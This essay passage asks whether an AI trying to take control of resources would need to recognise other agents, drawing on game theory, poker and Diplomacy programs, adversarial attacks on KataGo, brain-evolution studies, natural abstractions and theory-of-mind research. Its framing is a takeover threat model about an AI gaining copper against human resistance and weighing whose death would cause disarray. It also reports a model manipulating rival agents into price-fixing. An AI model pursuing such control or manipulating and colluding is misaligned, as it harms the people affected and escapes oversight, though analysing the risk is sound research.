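The left side is the smallest loss the defender can guarantee, even if the raider knows the defender's probabilities. The right side is the largest loss the raider can guarantee to inflict, even if the defender knows the raider's probabilities. Both are 0.75 tonnes in the guarding game. The raider guarantees this by going to A one night in four and to B on the others. If the AI always guards A, he takes 1 tonne on three nights in four, and if it always guards B, he takes 3 tonnes on one night in four. He goes to the less valuable depot more often because the AI usually guards the other one.

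A minimax strategy caps the AI's loss no matter what causes it, whether a storm or a thief who doesn't know what copper is worth. The AI doesn't have to know what its opponent wants, or whether it wants anything, so minimax play is the strongest support for the view that an AI could win without identifying agents.

The AI does have to know the game, however, which means having a complete list of possible raids and the loss from each. It also has to hide which depot it will guard. If a raider can read the guards' rota, he will always go to the unguarded depot. The AI would then lose an average of 1.5 tonnes a night by guarding A three nights in four, and would do better to guard A every night and lose 1. A storm doesn't respond to the rota, so an AI that isn't sure whether it has an opponent is also unsure which game it is playing.

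### Two-player poker

The theorem guarantees that a good strategy exists but doesn't make it easy to find. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built a program called Libratus to approximate an unbeatable strategy for it. Libratus first played against itself to improve at a simplified game, which treated similar hands alike and a $101 bet as a $100 bet. During a match, it worked out the later part of each hand in finer detail.

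In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists in the game, who were competing for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. It beat each of them, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about one every seven hands. (The big blind is a fixed stake that one player must put in before the betting starts.)

Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who changes strategy to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable in turn, as with the raider who sets up a false pattern. The program did record the professionals' bets as they looked for its weaknesses. Each night it picked out bet sizes that they often used and that its own plan handled only roughly, then calculated better replies. Most of these repairs would have worked equally well against anyone.

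Libratus shows that a program can beat the best people at a game of bluff with almost no information about them. This applies to a struggle over resources only as far as the struggle resembles poker. Like a chess engine, Libratus was built to face one opponent, and its programming specified every legal move that opponent could make.

### How weaker players beat stronger ones

The minimax guarantee holds only for the exact strategy, which programs for large games only approximate. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that minimax assumes the opponent has the same knowledge as the program. That assumption is reasonable for perfect play, but when the program relies on rough estimates of who is winning, its opponent may judge positions differently, and either may have weaknesses the other can exploit.

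Go programs turned out to have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go much better than any human. Their programs won more than 97% of games against it by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and beat such programs without a computer's help. The underlying weakness remained even after KataGo was trained to defend against the attack.

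Something similar happened in the strategy game Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. In a two-player version of the game, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria against top human players, and scored 78% overall after a correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained another program to beat it, which won 90.5% of the time. It still won 85.8% of the time when DORA could search for better moves during play. The researchers were not very surprised, since exploiting one fixed opponent is much easier than becoming hard to exploit.

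These attackers learned habits that happened to work against one opponent, without needing an explicit theory of what KataGo or DORA believed. Those habits were still knowledge about a particular opponent, and they were enough to defeat a player that was far better overall. An AI that was superhuman at business or hacking could likewise lose to a weaker rival that had spent a year studying its mistakes.

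It is less clear whether KataGo would have needed an opponent model to protect itself. In principle it would not, because Go has two players with opposed interests and a perfect player can't be beaten. But nobody can compute perfect play, and a program that detected an opponent repeatedly winning with strange moves would at least have evidence that its estimates were unreliable.

### More than two players

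With three or more players, even perfect calculation may not be enough. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can work out an equilibrium separately and safely play their part of it. Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how this can fail with more players. Several sellers simultaneously choose spots on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and if each seller picks one separately, their stands will probably not be evenly spaced.

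Shared interests cause the same difficulty. Suppose a second AI joins the guarding game as an ally and can also guard one depot. If one AI guards A and the other guards B, they lose nothing. But the two ways of splitting the depots are equally good, and if each AI picks a depot at random, they will both go to the same one half the time. More computing power won't help either AI predict the other's choice. They have to talk, or know something about each other's habits.

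Yet Brown and Sandholm also showed that a program can win at six-player poker, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Their program, Pluribus, learned by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single server, which they estimated cost about $144. It used no records of human play and never adapted to its opponents.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals, and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error was 25, so the margin is uncertain, but if Pluribus had no real advantage, the probability of a result at least that good would be about 3%. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and together they averaged a loss of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. One professional's result, taken alone, was not statistically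 significant.

Pluribus did make some assumptions about other players. When it looked ahead, it allowed for each of them to follow Pluribus's own usual strategy or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. It also kept track of how likely it would have been to reach the present situation with each hand it might hold, so that its bets would not give its cards away. This meant representing what any observer could learn from its behaviour, and a program that ignored this would bluff badly.

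Poker also gives players little reason to cooperate. An AI that needs suppliers, lenders or allies is in a different kind of game.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy was designed to be that kind of game. Seven players compete on a map of Europe for a majority of 34 supply centres. They move at the same time, and they usually have to support each other's units for a while to make progress. Support works only if both players' orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

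Bakhtin and his co-authors trained a new version of DORA for this seven-player game, again without human data. They entered one copy in games with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below the one-seventh, or 14.3%, that an average player would score. DORA wasn't a weak player, since a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. It had apparently learned ways of working together that SearchBot didn't share. Even two DORAs trained separately were incompatible with each other. A single copy of one scored between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other.

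A program that began with a model of human play and then improved by self-play did much better, scoring 36.3% against six SearchBots. SearchBots are programs that imitate people, so the experiment does not directly show how DORA would have done among humans.

The next year's program faced actual people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built Diplodocus, which tries to score well but pays a penalty for departing from what humans would do. After enough planning, the probability that it assigns to a move is roughly proportional to

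*τ* × e^(*Q*/*λ*)

where *τ* is the probability that a human would make the move, *Q* is how well the move is expected to score, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move X 80% of the time and move Y 20% of the time, though Y is better by one point. With *λ* at 10, the formula gives Y a probability of about 22%, close to what people do. With *λ* at 1 the figure is 40%, and at 0.25 it is 93%. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have fairly high values of *λ*, and so keep to human habits, while it uses a low value for its own moves.

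In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, each game had one program and six people, all playing anonymously. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all players with more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for the strength of opponents.

The formula combines a record of people's habits with the assumption that they want to win. Bakhtin and his co-authors report that earlier work found this kind of combination predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation alone. This is modest evidence that a predictor that represents what people want is worth having. It doesn't show that such a predictor is the most efficient, since a large enough set of records might have worked as well.

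Meta's CICERO then played the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Meta trained its dialogue model on more than 40,000 human games. Meta AI (2022) describes how CICERO uses the board and the conversation so far to predict, at each point, what the other players will probably do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that it infers players' beliefs and intentions from their messages and generates messages that serve its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than double the human average. It is hard to tell how much of its success came from inferring beliefs, because it also had a language model, a planning system and a huge record of human play.

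The history of these programs between 2017 and 2022 suggests that an AI needs a model of its opponents only when it has to work with them as well as defeat them. An AI on Earth with no factories of its own would begin by buying, borrowing and hiring, which looks much more like Diplomacy than poker.

### When an opponent model pays

Even in pure competition, a good opponent model can improve a player's score. Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied when this happens in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*. In their game, two players collect food on a small grid, and each can see only a short distance. They compared two versions of a learning program, only one of which had an extra component that used observations of the rival to map where it was probably heading.

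On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, where an equal share would be 3.5, the extra component gave an advantage of 0.64 pieces a game when visibility was poor and 0.41 when it was better. These figures are for the training method that worked well for both versions. When the researchers blanked out the predictions during play, the advantage of 0.64 became a deficit of 0.47. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that part of that drop may have come from the empty map disrupting the program.

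The benefit almost disappeared in two situations. One was a map with food packed closely together, where a player who lost one piece could quickly get another. An AI surrounded by unclaimed copper would similarly gain little from guessing which deposit its rival wanted. The other was a rival that could see the whole map and made for whatever food was nearest to the learner. Its target depended on where the learner was, which the learner already knew, so there was little left to infer. (This rival paid heavily for its spite, giving up about 2.2 pieces of its own for each piece it denied the learner.)

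Knowing where the rival was also reduced the need to predict its goal. When both versions were given a map of the rival's estimated position, the benefit of predicting its goal fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04 with good visibility, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with poor visibility. Predicting goals therefore seems to matter most when opponents are often out of sight, as people planning to resist an AI would try to be. The study is small, with three training runs for most settings, and several of its differences could be due to chance. It also tested only simple, hand-written rivals.

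A bad opponent model can be worse than none. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play 50-round games of hide-and-seek against simulated opponents. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker gains a point if their choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. As in the guarding game, there is a safe strategy. Tossing a coin gives an average score of zero against any opponent.

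The largest version of the language model Qwen2.5 lost an average of 13.0 points a game as seeker and 16.1 as hider against an opponent that modelled how the other player was learning. A much smaller version lost less, averaging 4.9 points as seeker and 11.1 as hider. Both would have done better by flipping a coin, so their choices must have followed patterns that the opponent could predict.

GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored about 9 points more per game as hider when asked to predict its opponent before choosing. As seeker, its gain was too small to distinguish from luck. When Xie and colleagues gave it the simulated opponent's actual beliefs, it made the best choice in 96.3% of cases, up from 66.7%. But when it had to infer those beliefs from the record of play, its estimates were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. The opponents were programs with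 known rules, and some of these tests covered only six games, so the results are a weak guide to how the newest models would do. They do show that a system can make good use of an opponent's beliefs when given them and still be poor at inferring them.

In all these games the designers told the program which player or piece was the opponent, so the experiments measure the benefit of modelling a known opponent. The guarding game measures the value of identifying the opponent in the first place, which depends on how likely an adaptive raider is and how much it could take.

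### Evidence from human brain size

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, also called the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved mainly because animals that live in groups have to keep track of allies, rivals and cheats. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if the hypothesis is right, dealing with other agents must have been hard, and doing it well must have helped animals enough to justify the energy. That would suggest that an AI competing with people needs this skill too.

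In 2018, the evolutionary biologists Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model that supported the opposite view. They calculated how large a brain and body would evolve under different mixtures of challenges, given the energy that brain tissue uses. Human-sized brains and bodies evolved in the model when the challenges were 60% ecological (an individual against nature, as when finding food alone), 30% cooperative (several individuals against nature) and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed to have been unimportant. If that is correct, most of the pressure to evolve large brains came from problems that don't involve outwitting anybody.

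The percentages are the mixture that makes the model's output match human beings. This match shows that such a mixture could have produced human brains, but not that it did. The percentages also don't divide neatly into social and non-social. People who hunt together are solving an ecological problem, but they have to anticipate one another to do it, so at least 40% of the mixture involves other agents in some way.

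González-Forero's later work makes the causes look less direct. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), he modelled the tripling of brain size in the human lineage over four million years and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species. In this model, brain size increased because it was genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles that develop late, not because selection favoured larger brains directly. This correlation arose when individuals faced a challenging ecology and had what appeared to be cumulative culture. So it may be partly wrong to ask which problems big brains evolved to solve. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) defend such models, arguing that nobody can run experiments on an event that happened once.

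Comparisons between living species give mixed results. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet and other ecological factors were consistently associated with brain size in primates, but also found some evidence that social life mattered. Another primate study, *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, measured how hard it is to find food by the distance an animal travels each day, and social difficulty by population density. Distance predicted whole-brain size better, but the two mattered about equally for the frontal pole, a region at the very front of the brain. Among 1,886 bird species, Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found that social bonds and territoriality affected brain size, but in directions that don't fit the social brain hypothesis.

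Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* found 44 studies of this kind, which used brain size relative to the body, the share of the brain taken up by the neocortex (its folded outer layer), or absolute volume. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) proposed in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* that culture may also be a driver in its own right. An animal that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother is using a social skill to solve an ecological problem.

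The evidence on the whole favours ecology, though not by enough to dismiss social pressures. It fits the idea that a mind could become highly capable mainly by solving technical problems, and that an AI might therefore be brilliant at engineering before it was any good at dealing with rivals. It is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI could win. Brain size measures how much tissue a set of skills needs, and a skill that needs little tissue may still be vital. For example, early humans who were excellent at finding food but never recognised an ambush would have lost their food to attackers.

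## Whether AI systems learn to recognise agents anyway

The evidence on brain size suggests that a mind could become very good at technical problems before it could deal with rivals. Language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, instead learned from the start by predicting text that people had written, much of it about what other people wanted and believed. An AI built this way might be good at recognising agents even if it didn't need that skill to take control of resources.

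There are two arguments that AI systems will learn to recognise agents even if taking control of resources doesn't require it. The first is that almost any capable learner would arrive at the concept of agency. The second applies only to AI trained on human writing, which can predict the next word better by modelling the writer.

### Natural abstractions

An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what is useful for prediction. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and where it is heading, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world allows good summaries like this and that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones.

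Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, set out the reasoning. Things mostly influence their neighbours, and noise destroys some information at each step. Suppose a yes-or-no fact passes along a chain of 20 people, each of whom gets it wrong one time in ten. The last person's version is right with a probability of

½ + ½ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.506

which is barely better than a coin toss. A fact that everyone repeats perfectly reaches the end intact. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalises this. If *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the information *I* that they carry about *X*₁ can never rise:

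*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) ≥ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₃) ≥ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₄) ≥ …

The amount of information can't increase from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it settles at some limit, after which each step passes on almost all of what remains. Distant observers can learn only from this remaining information, so they might end up with the same concepts.

Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be redundant, meaning that an observer can infer them from many separate parts of a system. Any small patch of a turning gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning, but only the patch around a particular atom shows how that atom is vibrating. A mining company's aims seem redundant too. An observer could infer that it wants to sell copper at a profit from its price list, contracts, job advertisements and lorry routes, even if one of these were missing. A saboteur who cuts lines only during storms leaves far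 fewer traces, so the argument from redundancy is weakest for the agents an AI would benefit most from finding.

Wentworth hoped to understand agency through natural abstractions. AXRP's podcast interview about this plan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), covers agency in bacteria that look for sugar and in financial markets. Erik and his co-authors report that Wentworth's hypothesis concerns systems produced by "local selection pressures", which would include brains shaped by evolution and neural networks shaped by training. Because the hypothesis is about what such systems tend to learn, it supports the view that an AI is likely to acquire the concept of agency, but not that it needs the concept.

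The hypothesis would be less plausible if two capable systems tracked quite different facts about the same surroundings, or if they used endless slightly different mixtures of properties, such as a gear's speed plus some fraction of its temperature, instead of a few distinct concepts. For agency in particular, the strongest evidence against it would be an AI that handled unfamiliar people very well but had nothing inside it that corresponded to their goals or beliefs.

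Even people don't always share concepts. One critic of Wentworth's proposal pointed out that some ancient cultures had no number zero, although their brains were nearly identical to ours. Another critic thought "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", because ideas of justice may depend on human instincts and history. "Agent" probably falls between the two. Bacteria seek sugar regardless of human history, but whether we call a company an agent may depend partly on human law.

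### Whether separately trained networks agree

Researchers can test part of the hypothesis by training neural networks separately and comparing them. Erik and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Networks that classify images often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers can often line up one network's internal representations with another's. But some features appear in only one network, and separate training runs of the same language model can generalise differently to new tasks. In one experiment on simple mathematical groups, networks with the same design learned different representations even when they were trained on the data in the same order.

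A stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks grow more alike as they become more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the evidence and proposed a more modest version. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the evidence supports agreement about which things are represented as most similar to each other. To measure this agreement between two networks, researchers might take a sentence about a bribe and list the ten sentences that each network represents most similarly to it. If the lists have seven sentences in common, the networks agree on 70% of that sentence's nearest neighbours.

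Two AIs might therefore agree that a bribe is more like a threat than like a flood, but still draw different conclusions from it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar language models' representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, so they took in the problem in similar ways and then processed it differently.

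*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't prove that networks represent the same thing, or anything at all. Two networks might group sentences about people together only because those sentences contain words like "she" and "wanted". Both would then fail to recognise a rival AI if nobody described it in such words.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's, and shows that the conditions still work when they hold only approximately. It also notes that people understand one another and that today's networks seem to contain many human concepts, but acknowledges no general guarantee that concepts will converge.

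### Learning to win at many games

Thane Ruthenis applied these ideas to agency in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022), an essay he labelled speculative. He began with a network trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids creatures and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network learned to pick out creatures, buzzsaws and coins, but it did not learn a general way to divide a scene into objects. Every buzzsaw looks and behaves the same, so a few simple rules were enough. The network also didn't need to represent the creatures as alive and the buzzsaws as inanimate, because both mattered only in making it less likely to finish the level.

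Ruthenis then imagined training a network on thousands of games with different rules. The network could learn separate habits for each game, but that would take up more and more memory. He argued that the efficient solution is a single procedure that finds winning actions given any set of rules.

He supported this with a toy model from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation in total, which it must divide among *N* environments. It can also spend *f*(*x*) of those bits on building a planner that contributes *x* bits in every environment. Each environment then gets

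*x* + (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N*

Suppose 1,000 bits are available in total, and a planner that contributes 20 bits in each environment takes 600 of them to build. With ten environments, habits alone supply 100 bits per environment, while the planner and the habits built from the remaining 400 bits supply only 60. With 1,000 environments, habits alone supply 1 bit per environment, compared with 20.4 when the planner is included.

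A network that relied on habits alone and still did well in very varied conditions would count against this argument. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that seemed to be an example until it was tested further. Researchers at Harvard and MIT found that it could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets, but its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random. That fits Ruthenis's view that habits generalise badly. An AI that understood people only through similar habits might do well until they started to resist it.

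According to the essay, any sufficiently powerful AI will itself be an optimiser. That doesn't mean it will recognise other optimisers. *Agency in Humans and AI* lists seven basic capacities that make up agency, including goals, planning and learning from mistakes. It puts theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others) among the additional capacities of more sophisticated agents. An AI could therefore have all seven basic capacities and still not recognise the mine owners as agents.

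Being able to plan makes it easier to understand other planners. An AI that can work out how to get copper for itself can run the same procedure with a mine owner's goal and knowledge, much as a chess engine uses one routine for both sides. It would still need a reason to try this on the mine owner and not on a river. Ruthenis thought efficiency would provide one. He wrote in a comment that an AI deciding whose death would cause the most disarray would think about people and social groups, because modelling their atoms would take far more computation and predict little better. Another commenter wondered whether a superhuman AI might gain enough from extra detail to abandon concepts that people understand. Ruthenis replied that it would use the finer concepts alongside the familiar ones.

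His argument also depends heavily on what the AI learns from. By his own account, a network learns only the abstractions its training requires. Training an AI on thousands of metallurgy problems would not require it to learn about metallurgists.

### Predicting the author

An AI trained on human writing would have a reason to learn to recognise agents. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and the next word depends on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins by claiming that root vegetables are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with that belief would say, even though the belief is false and rare.

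Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people mentioned in it, and that these representations influence what the models write.

Andreas illustrated both with an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who had written each article. He then trained a simple classifier to identify the type of author from the network's internal state after the fifth statement, and it was right 98% of the time.

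That is about the best anyone could do if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will, by chance, draw all five statements from one set 2 times in 32, and will then look like an author who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, the best possible guesser would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author. The network then produced articles consistent with that type 89% of the time, so the representation affected the output.

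In a larger example, researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. When they tested it on film reviews, a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Forcing that unit to a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

A model would be evidence against Andreas's argument if it predicted text very well but researchers could find nothing about the author in its internal states, or if altering what they found did not change its output. Incoherent text is also some evidence against it. In one of his samples, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also says she always made it for them as a child. Andreas regarded such errors as failures to keep track of a coherent author, but they could also mean that the model was imitating phrases. The samples came from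 a 2022 model, and such errors are much rarer now.

Even if Andreas is right, training a model to predict authors rewards it for representing people as they appear in writing. A mining company that buys up land through intermediaries doesn't write a first-person account of its plans.

### False-belief tests

Psychologists test theory of mind with false-belief tasks, in which the person taking the test must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The tester asks where Sally will look for it when she returns. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is, while most five-year-olds say the basket. An AI trying to get a lorry past a guard would need the same skill, because the guard will act on what he thinks is inside.

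In work first released in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, while the earlier GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon showed how fragile such results could be. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still said she believed it was full of chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read the label. It seemed to have learned the usual form of the story, in which somebody believes a false label.

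Later models improved, but unevenly. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better at understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion. SimpleToM, a test released the same year, covered behaviour as well as beliefs. In one story, Mary takes a closed can of crisps to the checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Models usually answered correctly that she doesn't know about the mould, yet they often predicted that she would complain instead of paying. Models that reason step by step before answering did much better.

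False-belief stories state what each character has seen and done, which makes it easier to work out what each one believes. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, did poorly without that help in Xie and colleagues' games of hide-and-seek. Success at false-belief stories is therefore weak evidence that a model could work out what a real rival believes, and no evidence that it could find a rival, because the stories name their characters.

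### Beliefs inside the network

Correct answers also don't show how a model reached them. Researchers look for internal representations with a probe, a simple classifier like the one Andreas used on his encyclopaedia. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the representation and see whether the answer changes as expected.

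In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used a probe on the internal activity of language models to read whether a character's belief was true or false, separately from what was really the case. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the researchers pushed the activity in the direction the probe had identified, the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions changed substantially.

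In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how a larger model, Llama 3 70B, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model labels each person, container and drink by its place in the story, and stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with beer. To answer the question, it finds the labels that match Bob and the bottle, then retrieves the word "beer". If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, another label lets the model use what he did to answer questions about her beliefs. When the researchers swapped labels between stories, the answers changed as this account predicts.

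This is good evidence that some models use representations of belief, but weaker evidence that they have a general concept of agency. A model could use almost the same mechanism to remember which shelf holds which box. The tests also involved human characters in short stories, so they don't show whether the model would use the same representation for a company, an ant colony or a rival AI that it had identified as an agent for itself.

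### Running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic.

It lost money, partly because customers could talk it into things, such as handing out discount codes. It also gave some items away. When someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, it didn't take the offer and said it would keep the request in mind.

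Claude easily recognised its customers as people with wants, but it tried to satisfy those wants at its own expense, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for being helpful. An AI can therefore be good at identifying agents and still lose resources to them. Newer models with better tools made the shop more profitable in a second phase later that year, although employees could still lead them into bad deals.

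Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate competing vending machines and can email one another. In results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, steered them towards expensive suppliers, and sold stock at a large markup to one that had run short. This required it to predict what its rivals would accept. However, it was told that the rivals were there, and its simulated customers couldn't organise against it or call the police. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another, which is further evidence that some current systems can treat other AIs as potential partners.

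### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can influence people who know nothing about it beforehand. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a non-political chat.

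The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second study after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. Professional canvassers took part in a third study.

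| Human persuaders | Points by which they changed people's views | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

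The AI doesn't seem to have won by understanding people better. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, whether or not the claims were true. Conversations in which the human persuaders concentrated on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than ones that relied mainly on facts.

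An AI may therefore be able to persuade many people using roughly the same approach for everyone, just as the AI that forecasts crowds works without knowing anyone's aims. The debating AI still had to follow each conversation and answer what the other person said. Even at human speed, it matched debaters who had trained for years, so it must have had some skill with people.

In the last study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, and professional fundraisers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6p. This is the study's closest evidence about an AI gaining resources, though the amounts were tiny and the money went to a well-known charity.

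The AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Participants had also volunteered to talk to a stranger, and the conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A mine owner who suspected that an AI was trying to get her mine could refuse to talk to it.

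### AI trained without human data

All of these language models learned from human writing, so their successes can't show whether an AI trained without it would develop a concept of agency. AlphaZero and DORA show that such an AI could be very capable, and *Agency in Humans and AI* notes that AlphaZero became stronger as its developers removed human input. But both programs had opponents built into their rules, so neither had to discover that opponents existed.

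The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that an AI trained on sensor readings from a city, for example, would learn the concept of an agent by itself. There is little direct evidence either way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the convergence of representations as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, which matter most for an AI that makes plans. Even if today's models share people's concepts, a superintelligence might not. *Natural Abstraction*, a mathematical essay, constructs cases in which minds share abstractions at some levels of capability but not at others.

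Wentworth proposed training AIs in simulated worlds whose abstractions the researchers already know, then looking inside the AIs for those abstractions. To test for a concept of agency, such a world might contain traders who react to the AI's purchases and floods that don't. The AI would get no human text and no labels distinguishing the two. Researchers could look for a representation that the AI uses for all the traders and none of the floods, alter it, and check whether the AI started to treat traders like floods. They could then add a kind of agent the AI had never encountered, such as a company run by many small programs, to find out whether the AI had learned a general concept of agency or only what traders are like.

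## Whether controlling a universe requires recognising anyone

Flint used Conway's Game of Life to ask what it takes to control a large region from a small one. The Game of Life is far simpler than a simulated world with traders and floods, and it contains no agents unless somebody builds them or they arise by chance. Flint's definition of an optimising system treats both guards and landslides as disturbances.

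### A picture on an enormous board

In Conway's Game of Life, cells turn on or off at each tick depending on their neighbours. Flint imagined a square board with 10³⁰ cells along each side. A designer chooses the contents of one corner, 10²⁰ cells by 10²⁰, which would cover about five square millimetres if the board were the surface of the Earth. The rest is random, and the designer doesn't get to see it. The designer's aim is to make the whole board look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ ticks.

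The picture has to be simple, and the board only has to match it approximately. The corner has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible arrangements, far fewer than the 2^(10⁶⁰) pictures that the board could show, so the designer cannot produce most pictures.

One approach would be to build an AI in the corner. People have made working computers out of Life cells, so in principle such an AI could sense its surroundings, form hypotheses and act on them. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, thought and action recognisably like an AI's. To control a region in this sense, the pattern must be able to arrange it into a chosen simple shape, such as a face. A supernova affects a large region but doesn't control it, because it can't arrange the region in this way.

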